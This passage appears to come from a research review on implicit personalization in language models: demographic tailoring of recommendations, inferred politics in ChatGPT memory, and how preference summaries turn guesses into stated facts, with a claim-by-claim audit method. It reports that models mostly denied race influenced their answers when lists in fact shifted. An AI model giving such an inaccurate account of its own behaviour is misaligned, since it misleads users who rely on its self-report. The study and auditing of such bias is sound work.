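After each list of recommendations, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the model, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The models nearly always answered yes when a Black or Hispanic user had stated their race, but at most 7.7 percent of the time when the user had only implied it. The researchers then looked at the lists for which the model had answered no. In these lists, the neighborhoods Gemini recommended to Black users were 17.8 percent Black on average, against 11.3 percent when the user had revealed nothing. The researchers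 found significant gaps like this for non-White users in every model, although some were tiny. For GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations to Black users, the two figures were 11.18 and 11.17 percent.

A "no" here is a generated answer, not a record of what produced the list. But users who ask will probably take it as information about the list, and for Gemini's neighborhoods it would mislead them.

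### Political views in ChatGPT's memory

The places in that study changed with cues in the same message. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, examined cues that ChatGPT had stored earlier, which is closer to how a preference summary works. They wrote four statements for a Republican user and four opposing ones for a Democratic user, on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs. None named a party. They either entered the statements in custom instructions, a text box where users describe themselves, or held conversations that led ChatGPT to save them to memory. An account with no stored information served as the neutral comparison.

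ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, then answered eight questions in new conversations, including how to improve America and what the world's three biggest problems are. To compare two answers, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different words that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
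|---|---|
| Republican and Democratic, both from memory | 0.24 |
| Republican and Democratic, both from custom instructions | 0.24 |
| Republican from memory and from custom instructions | 0.23 |
| Democratic from memory and from custom instructions | 0.30 |
| Republican and neutral | 0.25–0.26 |
| Democratic and neutral | 0.31–0.32 |

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu suggest that ChatGPT's default answers lean left, which would explain why the Democratic answers were closer to the neutral ones. That may be right, but the numbers can't establish it because the researchers asked six of the questions only once per version, which gives almost no information about how much the answers vary by chance. If two neutral answers to the same question typically had a similarity of 0.32, the Democratic statements would have changed the answers little and the Republican statements would have changed them more.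 If the usual figure were 0.25, the Republican result would be within normal variation. This is a real possibility, since the two sets of Republican answers were no more alike than answers for opposite parties.

The memory versions also differed in more than the four statements. The researchers repeated the Democratic statements up to ten times, but ChatGPT saved no memory entries, so they discussed each topic with it until it saved something. For the Republican user, 20 prompts against diversity programs and 10 about vaccination also failed to produce entries, so the researchers told ChatGPT to remember those views.

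The content of the answers is stronger evidence than the word counts. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT recommended church programs and secure borders to the Republican user with custom instructions, and education for girls and renewable energy to the Democratic one. The stored statements didn't mention churches, borders or energy. This is the same chain of guesses as in Sam's padded summary. Answers about the effects of climate change were nearly the same for everyone, and the choice of news stories had no clear relation to politics. The study supports the claim that inferred politics can influence an answer, but it had too few repeats to measure the size of the effect reliably.

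### Age and nationality

The best recent evidence on age comes from the movie study. The researchers wrote 50 sets of matched conversations with cues for nine groups and asked five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to recommend five movies. Cues for a child or a Black user changed the recommendations of all five models. Cues for an adult changed them in only two models, and cues for a White user in none. As in Kantharuban and colleagues' study, White users got roughly what the model gave by default.

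Recommending children's movies to someone who talks about playground games may be helpful. The user could be a child, a parent or a primary school teacher, and the test can't distinguish between them.

Sam's history contains several cues. When *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* combined two cues, the recommendations changed by 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the changes that each cue caused alone. Adding up the effects of single cues would therefore exaggerate how much a history like Sam's changes an answer.

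Evidence on nationality is thinner. Jin and colleagues' test of British and American English comes closest, but it has the weaknesses described above. Names are another possible cue. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu summarize research in which models linked names to particular cultures, with pronounced effects for Korea, India and Russia. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* cites Pawar and colleagues (2025) as evidence that names affect the cultural presumptions in models' answers. For example, a user called Min-jun who asks for a dinner idea might get a Korean dish that a user called Peter wouldn't. A counterfactual pair would show whether the name made the difference, but not whether Min-jun wanted Korean food. A name is also weak evidence of where someone lives or what citizenship they hold.

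### Do models keep stereotypes out of serious advice?

The person who measured how emojis affect Llama's gender reading later tested three much newer models: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. This experiment is also informal and unreviewed, but its results complicate the earlier findings.

The models stereotyped characters by name in invented stories, where one named José earned about $42,000 and one named Wei about $111,000. But when users named José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for each. In 40 answers about chest symptoms, no name led a model to treat the symptoms as probably harmless.

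One test involved two users who never stated their class. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Gemini later estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million, about ten times its estimate of around $85,000 for the second. Its salary advice to them, $147,500 and $145,000, differed by less than 2 percent.

Book recommendations, however, varied with the tone of the request. A request that began "hii" and included a smiling emoji tended to produce romances, while a blunt version tended to produce science fiction and thrillers. Afterward, the models described the first user as probably a woman. To explain the difference, the experimenter proposes that training has taught these models to keep stereotypes out of answers where using them would look like discrimination, but not where it would look like a matter of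 taste.

The much larger study of inconsistent cues gives this idea some support. It tested models including GPT-5.2 on 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice that shouldn't depend on race or gender. Names and earlier conversations made little difference to the average advice for Black and White users. Dialect and explicit labels often did, but not always in the same direction. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which racial group did better. The same was true of gender. A tester who used a single cue would have reached a different conclusion about race than the majority of cues supported 32.4 percent of the time.

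GPT-5.2's salary recommendations also differed, by about $1,239, between users it classified as Black and users it classified as White, although its medical and legal advice showed no such difference. That gap is less than 1 percent of a salary like those in the informal experiment. Newer models may well limit the effect of a guess on such advice without removing it.

Housing is a harder case for the hypothesis because choosing a neighborhood is a matter of taste, but steering people to one by race is a classic form of discrimination. All the chatbots in Kantharuban and colleagues' study steered users this way when they stated their race, and a hobby or a job could be enough to prompt it. Those models date from 2024. Newer ones may behave differently, but none of these studies repeated the test on them.

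The contrast between salaries and books may also have a simpler explanation. A salary question that gives the job, city and experience leaves little room for anything else to matter. "Recommend a book" leaves almost everything open, so a small cue can have a large effect even if the model has learned nothing about discrimination. Career recommendations are also fairly open but reportedly changed little, which favors the experimenter's explanation. However, the salary and book tests used different cues, and an emoji may suggest a light-hearted book for reasons unrelated to gender.

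A fair test would use the same cues with four kinds of request: serious and open, serious and narrow, casual and open, and casual and narrow. If models suppress stereotypes where they look like discrimination, the cues should have little effect on answers to serious requests, even open ones. If openness is what matters, Sam's knitting should influence the answer to "What career would suit me?" as much as the answer to "What should I read?" The existing results fit both explanations, and small open models don't show the same restraint. In three of them, pushing the internal activations towards high socio-economic status raised the recommended salary by 141 percent.

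### When tailoring is a service and when it is bias

The best argument for tailoring is that if the default answer already suits one group, a model that ignores everyone's background gives other groups worse service, or makes them write more to get the same service. At the universities GPT-4o listed for White users, about 78 percent of students were White when the user gave no cue and 80 percent when the user stated their race. For Black users, stating their race raised the share of Black students from 9 to 28 percent. On this view, a model that declines to guess still treats everyone as the typical user in its training data. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* also cites earlier work that found tailoring by group made answers more helpful.

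This argument depends on what people want from a recommendation. The share of students of the user's own race measures how well a list of universities matches the user's group. It doesn't measure satisfaction, and many Black students don't choose a university by its share of Black students.

The best argument against tailoring is that two people who ask for the same thing should get the same help, especially with a decision as big as where to live. Kantharuban and colleagues point to redlining, which denied minority groups housing and services outside certain areas of US cities. A model that infers race from a hobby and then picks neighborhoods by race can reproduce that separation without the user noticing. Such a model also fails users who don't fit the stereotype, since people of any race can play basketball. Tailoring can be poor even when users welcome it. When users said they were Black,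 the neighborhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended contained only 7.8 percent of the Black population of the three cities, while Gemini's contained more than half.

Both sides can accept that "Keep in mind that I am Black" is a request to take race into account. They disagree about cues that the user didn't intend as information. Kantharuban and colleagues think the model should make demographically neutral assumptions unless the user wants personalization. That rule is sensible for a salary figure, where race has no legitimate role and ignoring it doesn't make the answer less useful. The rule is harder to apply to neighborhoods, because their results suggest that the default answers weren't neutral.

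Jin and colleagues would decide case by case whether to tailor an answer to the user's background. They ask whether tailoring does more good and for whom, whether it breaks a law, and whether people would accept it if they knew about it. People would be unlikely to accept hidden tailoring of neighborhood recommendations. The model can also recommend five neighborhoods without guessing anything about the user. It can include several kinds of place and explain how they differ, or ask what matters to the user before recommending anything.

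These remedies require the developer to know that tailoring is happening. Users have more trouble detecting it, because the chatbot mostly answered "no" when asked about it if race was only implied. They would learn more by sending the request several times with the hobby and several times without it, then comparing the lists.

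## How a guess becomes a statement in a preference summary

A model can pad Sam's summary with guesses even when nobody asks it to describe an "older European woman". In a typical system, a model explains Sam's choices, generalizes from the explanations and summarizes the result in a few sentences. Later it merges those sentences with newer evidence, and another model reads the text before it answers Sam. A guess can enter at any of these steps, and each later step makes its origin harder to find.

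### Explaining a choice

Ryan and colleagues built SynthesizeMe, one of the more careful methods for turning comparisons into a summary, which they call a persona. A *judge* model receives the persona and some of the user's past comparisons, and predicts which of two new answers the user will prefer. The researchers ordered each user's comparisons by time and used the first half for training, the next 20 percent for validation and the last 30 percent for the final test.

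The method has four steps:

1. A model reads a question and two answers from the training comparisons, speculates about which answer the user preferred and why, and makes a prediction. A program discards the reasoning if the prediction is wrong.
2. The program makes ten such attempts on random subsets of the comparisons. It keeps the set of reasoning that best predicts the user's validation choices when the model has it as context.
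3. A model turns that reasoning, and the comparisons it explains, into a persona.
4. The program repeats the first two steps with the persona in the prompt, and keeps the comparisons that work best as examples.

In slightly simplified notation, with $i$ and $j$ running over the ten attempts:

$$\mathcal{R}^* = \arg\max_{i}\ \text{Eval}\big(\text{Bootstrap}(D_{\text{train}}, \varnothing)_i,\ D_{\text{val}}\big)$$

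$$\pi = \text{SynthesizePersona}(\mathcal{R}^*, \Theta)$$

$$\mathcal{E}^* = \arg\max_{j}\ \text{Eval}\big(\text{Bootstrap}(D_{\text{train}}, \pi)_j,\ D_{\text{val}}\big)$$

Bootstrap is the first step, and the empty set $\varnothing$ means the model has no information about the user yet. $\Theta$ is the prompt for writing personas, $\pi$ is the persona, and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is the final set of examples.

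Ryan and colleagues describe the reasoning in the first step as pure speculation, and their prompt tells the model "It's okay to be wrong". That is a sensible way to generate ideas if a later test removes the bad ones, but the test checks the prediction, not the explanation. A model could explain Sam's choice of the shorter knitting answer by saying that Sam wanted to start knitting, or that Sam is an older woman who finds long instructions tiring. Both explanations predict the shorter answer, so both pass the test.

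The test is also small. The median PRISM user in this benchmark made 22 comparisons, which leaves about four for validation, and the median Chatbot Arena user made 7, which leaves only one or two. If each of the ten attempts guessed by independent coin tosses, the chance that at least one predicted all four PRISM choices correctly would be 48 percent. A real model does better than a coin, and its attempts aren't independent, but four correct predictions are still weak evidence for a description of a person.

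### What the personas added

The table shows the judge's accuracy on PRISM when Llama 3.3 70B was both the judge and the persona writer. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Each figure has a 95 percent margin of error of about ±1.25 points.

| What the judge received about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% |
| Demographics reported by the user | 53.9% |
| A running list of "insights", imitating ChatGPT's memory | 54.2% |
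| Persona only | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.0% |

The improvement from the examples exceeded the margins of error. The persona didn't help, either alone or when added to the examples. The useful part was the user's actual choices, which a system discards when it passes on only a summary. The examples also include some of the model's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of those choices.

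Personas did better in other settings. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.7 percent on Chatbot Arena without any information about the user, and 59.2 percent with personas that it wrote using the larger model's prompt. These scores have margins of error of about 4 points each way, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On PRISM, adding the personas raised its accuracy from 52.8 to 55.0 percent. Ryan and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on many users' comparisons, without personalizing it. It beat all of these PRISM scores, with 63.5 percent for the 70B version.

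The researchers also checked whether the personas described the right people. PRISM users had written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each persona strongly matched that statement. Personas by Llama 70B matched their own user 56.1 percent of the time and a randomly chosen user 46 to 47 percent of the time. The personas therefore contain some information about the individual, but nearly half would also fit someone else.

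### Where a persona gets an age

Ryan and colleagues used an optimization program to produce the final persona prompt. The program tried 20 candidate instructions and 20 sets of sample personas, and favored those that led to better predictions for a group of validation users. The winning samples then appear in the prompt for every later user as examples of a good persona.

Some of these samples assert identity traits. One, from the prompt for Llama 8B, describes a "Reflective" user and includes the line "Age: Late 20s to early 30s". The paper includes the reasoning behind this persona. The user had preferred detailed answers about meditation and moral responsibility, and a more interactive answer about music. Nothing in the reasoning concerns age. PRISM records its users' ages, but the paper doesn't compare the guess with the user's real age.

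Another sample introduces "Alex" as a 30-year-old, with no qualifier, but says Alex is "likely" to be drawn to certain careers. A reader would reasonably conclude that the age was known and the careers were guessed. A third sample, from the prompt for Llama 70B, concerns someone who liked concise answers and practical advice about managing work and family. It calls the user a likely busy professional. This guess is hedged and has some basis in the topics, but plenty of people who aren't busy also want short answers.

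The winning instructions are stranger than the samples. The one for Llama 8B casts the model as a detective who needs a persona to solve a case. The one for Llama 70B calls for a persona that acknowledges the user's "struggles with pessimism and hopelessness" and desire to create positive change. The optimizer presumably took this from particular users' data, but the instruction applies to every user.

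It may have affected at least one persona. A PRISM user, called user1118 in the paper, made comparisons on topics including a kale salad, a television series about Wrexham's football club and organized religion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's persona for this user includes a wish for personalized and interactive responses, an appreciation of contemporary approaches, an interest in art and views on creating positive change. All of these are in the Llama 70B instruction in nearly the same words, though the persona leaves out the instruction's reference to hopelessness. Most likely, Gemini received that instruction and copied from it.

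When ten models wrote personas for user1118, however, none stated an age or a gender. Most of the text is about how the person likes answers to be written. Ryan and colleagues also plotted personas by similarity and found no clear clusters by demographic group, which suggests that the personas don't simply restate users' demographics. The plot can't rule out wrong guesses, though, because a persona that described a 60-year-old as 30 wouldn't sit near the personas of other 60-year-olds either. SynthesizeMe can evidently produce invented identity traits, but only a claim-by-claim audit of many summaries could establish how often such methods do so.

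### What summarizers are told to write

The wording of a prompt affects how much room a model has to guess. Two other methods are useful comparisons. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PLUS, which trains a summarizer and a reward model together. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a summarizer that updates an existing summary as new choices arrive.

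| Method | What the summarizer should write | How the next model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe, before optimization | The person's preferences and "anything we might know about them" | As the user's persona |
| The memory imitation tested by Ryan and colleagues | Insights that are "maximally informative about the user" | Under the heading "KNOWN FACTS/INSIGHTS" |
| PLUS, for PRISM users | What the user preferred about the chosen answers, in under 50 words, without focusing on topics | To the reward model, as "the summary of my preferences" |
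| Liu and colleagues | Comprehensive preferences in concise language, combined with any older summary | As the user's preferences |

The phrase "anything we might know" encourages a model to describe the person as well as their preferences. "Maximally informative" is worse because, if accuracy is ignored, "Sam is an older woman" is more informative than "Sam asked about knitting."

PLUS has the safest instruction for Sam because it tells the summarizer to ignore topics. Knitting, bread and weightlifting are all topics, so the summarizer has almost nothing left from which to guess a gender. It could still write that Sam likes brief answers. But ignoring topics also leaves out some real preferences, and 50 words leave little room to write "probably" or to mention the choice behind each statement.

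The prompts in the table don't require evidence status. As the last column shows, an extracted insight then becomes a known fact. In PLUS, the summarizer's inference reaches the reward model in the first person, as though Sam had written it. A model should give a lot of weight to what users say about themselves, but nothing in this input shows that Sam didn't say it.

PRISM-X, another personalization study, instructs the summarizer both to infer hidden preferences and to separate facts from inferences. This is better than asking only for inferences, but the separation helps only if it remains in the text that the answering model reads and that model treats facts and inferences differently.

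### How much a "probably" is worth

Suppose that half of all users are women and half are men, and that women are three times as likely as men to ask about knitting. These numbers are invented. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the odds that Sam is a woman ($W$) and not a man ($M$) after the knitting question ($k$):

$$\frac{P(W \mid k)}{P(M \mid k)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(k \mid W)}{P(k \mid M)} = \frac{1}{1} \times \frac{3}{1} = 3.$$

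Three-to-one odds that the user is a woman are a probability of 75 percent, so 25 of every 100 users who ask Sam's question are men. A summary that contains "the user is a woman" is wrong about all 25, while "the user is probably a woman" fairly describes the evidence for all 100.

Now Sam asks which yarn to buy for the pattern. Anybody who knits needs yarn, so after the knitting question, the yarn question is about as likely from a man as from a woman. The right multiplier is therefore 1, and the probability that Sam is a woman is still 75 percent. If a summarizer instead treated the yarn question as a second cue that is three times as common among women, it would multiply the odds again and arrive at nine to one, or 90 percent. That figure implies wrong guesses about 10 users in 100, but the summarizer would be wrong about 25.

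Repeated cues like this are common in real evidence because people ask follow-up questions. In a list, three comparisons about one scarf look like three separate pieces of evidence. A model writing a summary doesn't usually calculate odds, but it can make the same error if its confidence rises each time the word "yarn" appears.

### How a line survives an update

A summary that a system keeps for months needs updating. Liu and colleagues describe the update as

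$$P^{k_2} \sim \pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid P^{k_1}, H^{[k_1,k_2)}\big),$$

where $P^{k_1}$ is the old summary and $H^{[k_1,k_2)}$ is the set of choices since then. The choices from before $k_1$ aren't in the formula, so the updating model, like the answering model, can't check an old line against the choices that produced it. The prompt instructs it to combine the old preferences with recent behavior and to remove conflicts. If nothing recent conflicts with a line, the line stays.

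In a real example from the paper's appendix, the user's history was 16 pairs of comments, mostly from a forum for supporters of Hillary Clinton. Qwen3-8B, without the researchers' extra training, summarized the first eight choices and then updated the summary with the other eight.

In the first of these choices, the user had rejected a comment about gun control. Qwen's reasoning included the sensible guess that the user "might be less engaged with that particular topic" or might hold a different view. Its summary then stated the opposite, listing gun control among the issues on which the user favored serious discussion. The updated summary repeated the error, describing the user as seeking substantive analysis of issues like gun control, although none of the next eight choices involved guns.

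The update also added a new error. The user had chosen a comment calling for a charismatic candidate who would campaign on economic populism, but the new summary described somebody who puts experienced leadership above charisma or populism.

Other mistakes in the reasoning don't reach the summary. In a separate run, Qwen reasoned that the user was "a new user from Australia", when the user had only preferred a comment whose writer was Australian. Confusing a text's author with its reader could easily have produced a wrong nationality, but the final summary didn't mention Australia. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have found this error without learning that it did no harm to the summary. The gun control error was visible in the summary, but only the reasoning showed that the model had started from a better idea.

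Liu and colleagues identified the gun control and charisma errors themselves, and report that their own trained model stays closer to the evidence. That seems right for gun control. They also criticize an older model for writing that the user rejects humor, even though the user had chosen a joke about a misprinted date on Trump's website, but their own model's updated summary says much the same. The researchers selected this one user, so the example shows how errors can carry over into a summary, but not how often they do.

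Bayes' rule adds a further reason to worry about flat statements. Suppose Sam later asks how to trim a beard, and that this question is 20 times as likely to come from a man. Starting from 75 percent, the odds of "woman" fall from 3 to 3/20, which is a probability of 13 percent. The earlier guess gives way, as it should. Starting from the mistaken 90 percent, the probability falls to 31 percent. But if the summary treats "woman" as certain, the calculation for any new evidence $e$ is

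$$P(W \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid W) \times 1}{P(e \mid W) \times 1 + P(e \mid M) \times 0} = 1.$$

However strongly the beard suggests a man, the result doesn't change.

A language model doesn't have to follow this formula. It may well delete "woman" on reading about the beard, and it probably will if Sam writes "I'm a man". Weaker evidence is harder to handle because the line doesn't record that it started as a 75 percent guess from one question about knitting. Without that record, the model has no good way to determine whether a few mildly contrary cues should outweigh the line. It might even use the old line to interpret the new evidence, and infer that Sam is asking about a husband's beard.

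In SynthesizeMe's last step, the model uses the persona to reason about the comparisons again, and the program then selects examples from the results. A guess in the persona can influence which examples the program selects and how the model explains them. The examples may then appear to confirm the persona, though they come from the same choices it was based on.

### When another model reads the summary

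A model that reads a preference summary can make a further inference about the user. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, a summary described a user as valuing "personalization, autonomy, and balanced perspectives". When the user asked about the appeal of owning cats, GPT-4 suggested that cats' independence might suit the user's own "appreciation for independence" and wrote of people who value self-sufficiency.

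The summarizer was told to describe what the user liked about answers, but when the assistant answered the question about cats, it treated the summary as a description of the user's character. That is harmless in a question about cats, but the same kind of reading could turn "likes brief, plain answers" into a conclusion that Sam can't follow a detailed training plan. If the system later used that conversation as evidence for a new summary, it could list the assistant's own remark as one of Sam's traits.

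The summaries are also used in more places than the evidence they were based on, as Chen and colleagues intended with POPI. In SynthesizeMe, even personas written by the 3-billion-parameter Llama improved GPT-4o mini's predictions. Liu and colleagues used summaries of people's choices between comments to predict which news items the same people would prefer. Accuracy was 74.9 percent with summaries by their trained summarizer and 57.9 percent with summaries by the untrained Qwen model.

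Because of the same portability, a small model's guess can influence a much stronger model, and a guess based on comments about politics can influence a task where nobody has tested it.

### Predicting a choice without describing the person

POPI, PLUS and the method of Liu and colleagues all train their summarizers on how well the summaries predict real choices. This might seem enough to keep false guesses out of the summaries, since a false description ought to predict badly.

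The three rewards differ in detail. Liu and colleagues reward a summary $P$ with the probability that a reading model $M$ gives to the item the user actually chose, $p$, over the rejected item, $n$, in context $c$:

$$r(P) = p_M(p \succ n \mid P, c).$$

Nam and colleagues use the logarithm of such a probability. Chen and colleagues give a higher reward when the summary makes the answering model favor the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than a reference model does without the summary. Before this stage, Liu and colleagues also create 540,000 training examples by having a model write several summaries of each history, discarding those that lead to a wrong prediction and merging the rest. They describe the discarded summaries as inaccurate or inconsistent.

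"Inaccurate" here means that the model reading the summary predicted the wrong item, whether or not the summary's statements are true. Suppose Sam chooses the shorter answer in 8 of 10 new comparisons. One summary contains "likes brief answers" and another contains "is a busy professional". If the reading model associates busy professionals with a preference for brief answers, it predicts the shorter answer every time with either summary, and both score 8 out of 10, even if Sam is retired.

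A group-based guess can improve predictions even if it is often false. Three quarters of the knitters in the earlier example are women. Suppose that 70 percent of women but only 30 percent of men prefer exercise plan A to plan B, whether or not they knit. The plans are equally popular across the whole population, so a reader who ignores the knitting can do no better than chance. The table compares three summaries of a knitter, on the assumption that the reader takes "is a woman" to mean a 70 percent chance of choosing plan A and "is probably a woman" to mean 60 percent, which is the true share of knitters who prefer plan A.

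| Line in the summary | Correct predictions | Average probability of the real choice | Average logarithm of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line about gender | 50% | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| "is probably a woman" | 60% | 0.52 | −0.673 |
| "is a woman" | 60% | 0.54 | −0.696 |

Higher is better in every column. The two lines about gender tie on the share of correct predictions, which SynthesizeMe uses to select its reasoning, so that measure gives no reason to keep the "probably". The flat statement scores higher on average probability, which is the form of Liu and colleagues' reward. Only on the logarithm does the line with "probably" score higher, and there the flat statement scores slightly below no line at all. For the men who knit, either line leads to a correct prediction only 30 percent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

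A logarithmic reward doesn't fully solve the problem. In PLUS, the reward model trains on the summaries as they improve, so it could learn that "woman" in these summaries means a 75% chance that the user is a woman. Training would then not penalize the summary for stating the guess as fact. Another model given the same summary, without that training, would take "woman" literally.

The table shows what the rewards allow, but the incentive to guess may be weak in practice. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on PRISM, users' real demographics didn't help Llama 70B predict their choices, though they raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 51.7 to 55.0 percent. Guessing a user's age and gender can't improve predictions much if knowing them adds little. So guesses probably enter summaries more because prompts invite them and nothing removes them than because they improve predictions.

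Training on prediction removes some bad explanations. Nam and colleagues tested PLUS on simulated users whose only preference was for either cats or dogs. An untrained summarizer sometimes missed this and wrote that the user liked short, factual information. After training, the summaries named the right animal. Accuracy on users who preferred birds or rabbits, which hadn't appeared in training, was 93.7 percent with the trained summarizer and 85.8 percent with the untrained one. Training would also remove a false guess about Sam if the guess led to enough wrong predictions, for example if the reader expected an older woman to prefer the gentler plan and Sam kept choosing the harder one.

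Real people are harder to predict. On new conversations with PRISM users it had seen in training, PLUS predicted 62.9 percent of choices correctly, against 59.8 percent for a model that treats everyone alike. For users it had never seen, the summaries made prediction worse, with 59.7 percent correct for PLUS against 62.9 percent for the model without personalization. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the dataset compared with the variety of its users. A summary also has the least evidence behind it when the user is new, like Sam.

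Some guesses have no effect on the choices in the test, so rewarding accurate prediction neither encourages nor discourages them. For example, whether Sam is European makes no difference to a comparison between two jokes. Chen and colleagues found that POPI's training tends to shorten summaries, and they suggest this is because only content that helps prediction earns a reward. Such training might well remove "European", but it might also remove hedges like "probably" and "judging by one bread recipe", which often help prediction just as little.

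## Auditing a summary claim by claim

A summary can predict Sam's choices well and still contain false statements about Sam, so its predictive accuracy doesn't show whether evidence supports each claim. To check this, an auditor splits the summary into single claims, compares each one only with the evidence, labels it, and counts the labels.

### Splitting and labeling

"Older European woman" is three claims, since Sam could be any one of these things without the others. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a paper on checking answers against retrieved documents, splits a conjunction whenever its parts could get different labels, and keeps every negation, date and quantity. It also drops hedges, but an auditor of user profiles should keep them, because "probably a woman" and "a woman" are different claims. Calling Sam "she" also states a gender, even if the summary never uses the word "woman".

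Sun and colleagues sort claims into four classes. The examples are theirs.

| Label | What the claim does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | "Enjoys rock climbing", about someone who called a climbing trip amazing |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | "Might be a night owl", about someone still watching anime at 4 a.m. |
| Stereotype | Relies on what is typical of a group or occupation | "Has a modern, functional apartment", about a software engineer |
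| Fabricated | Has no basis in the evidence | "Wants to meet someone adventurous", about someone who mentioned climbing and a cat |

The first two classes are acceptable personalization and the other two are over-inference, which gives the rate

$$\text{over-inference rate} = \frac{\text{stereotype claims} + \text{fabricated claims}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

Some claims are partly supported. If a user mentions a French tram line, "lives in France" is a fair inference, but "lives in Lyon" may be too specific. *GraphProfiler* (2026), which audits guesses about people's personal attributes, records whether the texts support each guess fully, partly or not at all. It also records the kind of support, from direct disclosure through concrete clues to "weak aggregate cues only". An auditor who uses the four classes could add a similar note, or split the claim into "France" and "Lyon".

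### Twelve claims about Sam

Suppose that a summarizer produced a longer version of Sam's padded summary:

> Sam asked about a knitting pattern, a bread recipe and a weightlifting plan. She likes brief answers, metric units and advice without praise. She is an older European woman who is new to weights, bakes every weekend and has grandchildren.

| | Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked about a knitting pattern | The request | Grounded |
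| 2 | Asked about a bread recipe | The request | Grounded |
| 3 | Asked about a weightlifting plan | The request | Grounded |
| 4 | Likes brief answers | Chose the shorter knitting answer | Reasonable |
| 5 | Likes metric units | Chose the metric recipe | Reasonable |
| 6 | Likes advice without praise | Chose the plan without praise | Reasonable |
| 7 | Is older | Knitting, at most | Stereotype |
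| 8 | Is European | Metric units, at most | Stereotype |
| 9 | Is a woman | Knitting, at most | Stereotype |
| 10 | Is new to weights | The request for a plan, perhaps | Borderline |
| 11 | Bakes every weekend | None, since one request doesn't reveal a habit | Fabricated |
| 12 | Has grandchildren | None, beyond the guesses in 7 and 9 | Stereotype |

Claim 10 is hard to label. People who ask for a weightlifting plan are often beginners, so the claim could be a sensible one-step inference from the request. It could also come from the guess that Sam is an older woman. The rate is 5 out of 12, or 42 percent, if the claim is reasonable and 6 out of 12, or 50 percent, if it isn't. Experienced lifters ask for plans too, so the stricter label seems better, but an auditor should report both figures.

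Claim 12 could be called fabricated instead of stereotyped. That choice doesn't matter for the rate, because both labels count as over-inference.

The rate also depends on how the auditor splits the text. Treating "older European woman" as a single claim would leave four over-inferences among ten claims, or 40 percent, although the summary hasn't changed. An auditor who compares two summarizers therefore needs to split both summaries the same way. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore, an established measure of factual precision, is also sensitive to how text is split. The paper recommends discarding any subclaim that the original sentence doesn't support, because splitting can introduce errors.

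A summarizer could also lower its over-inference rate by adding trivial claims. Four more restatements of Sam's requests would lower the rate from 50 to 38 percent without removing any guesses, so the auditor should also report the number of over-inferences.

The labels don't record how confidently each claim is worded. "Probably a woman" is still a stereotype when it is inferred from knitting, but it does less harm than the flat statement. A separate column for hedges would record that difference.

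### Why the truth about Sam must not decide the label

If the auditor could phone Sam and accepted every claim that turned out to be true, the rate would depend on who Sam is. If the woman in Lyon is new to weights, bakes every weekend and has grandchildren, all 12 claims are true of her and the rate would be zero. If the man in Melbourne is an experienced lifter who rarely bakes and has no grandchildren, the rate for the same text would be 50 percent. A developer could then lower a summarizer's rate just by testing it on more typical users.

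It is still worth recording in a separate column whether each claim is true, because this can show how often the stereotyped claims are right and for which users they are wrong. The judge in Sun and colleagues' study labels each claim from the evidence, then separately marks it as correct, partly correct, incorrect or unverifiable.

### Swapping one cue

A claim audit shows which lines lack support but not always which cue produced them. For that, the auditor can rerun the summarizer on a counterfactual pair. If the knitting pattern becomes a woodworking pattern and everything else stays the same, the summarizer might write:

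> Sam asked about a woodworking pattern, a bread recipe and a weightlifting plan. He likes brief answers, metric units and advice without praise. He is a European man who bakes every weekend and has a home workshop.

"Older", "woman" and "has grandchildren" disappear after the swap, so they probably came from the knitting. The workshop may be a reasonable inference from the woodworking. Both texts still include "European", because the metric recipe was in both sets of evidence, and "bakes every weekend", which the model invented regardless of the craft. Someone who relied on the swap alone would miss these two errors.

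The swap also helps with the borderline claim, "new to weights", which disappeared although Sam's weightlifting request hadn't changed. To check whether this was chance, the auditor should again generate several summaries from each version. If "new to weights" appeared in 15 of 20 knitting summaries and 4 of 20 woodworking summaries, a gap that large would arise only about once in 800 tests if the craft made no difference. In that case, the auditor should label most of those lines "stereotype".

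*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), the largest swap test of summaries, analyzed 928,568 summaries that four models wrote of synthetic résumés. The researchers changed only the applicant's name and ran the model twice for each name, with different random seeds. The repeats matter because they show how much a summary varies when nothing about the applicant has changed. The first three sentences of each summary had to restate the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant suited the job.

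The factual sentences stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the fourth sentence varied more. In the three open models, large shifts in wording were more common after a change of name than after a change of seed, while GPT-4o mini stayed close to its baseline. One of Llama's summaries for a chief executive's job credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff", and another, for the same applicant under a different name, listed "staff management". But 72 to 88 percent of the large name-related shifts occurred in cases where the wording was also unstable with the name held fixed. Without repeated runs with the same name, a tester would have attributed much of this instability to names.

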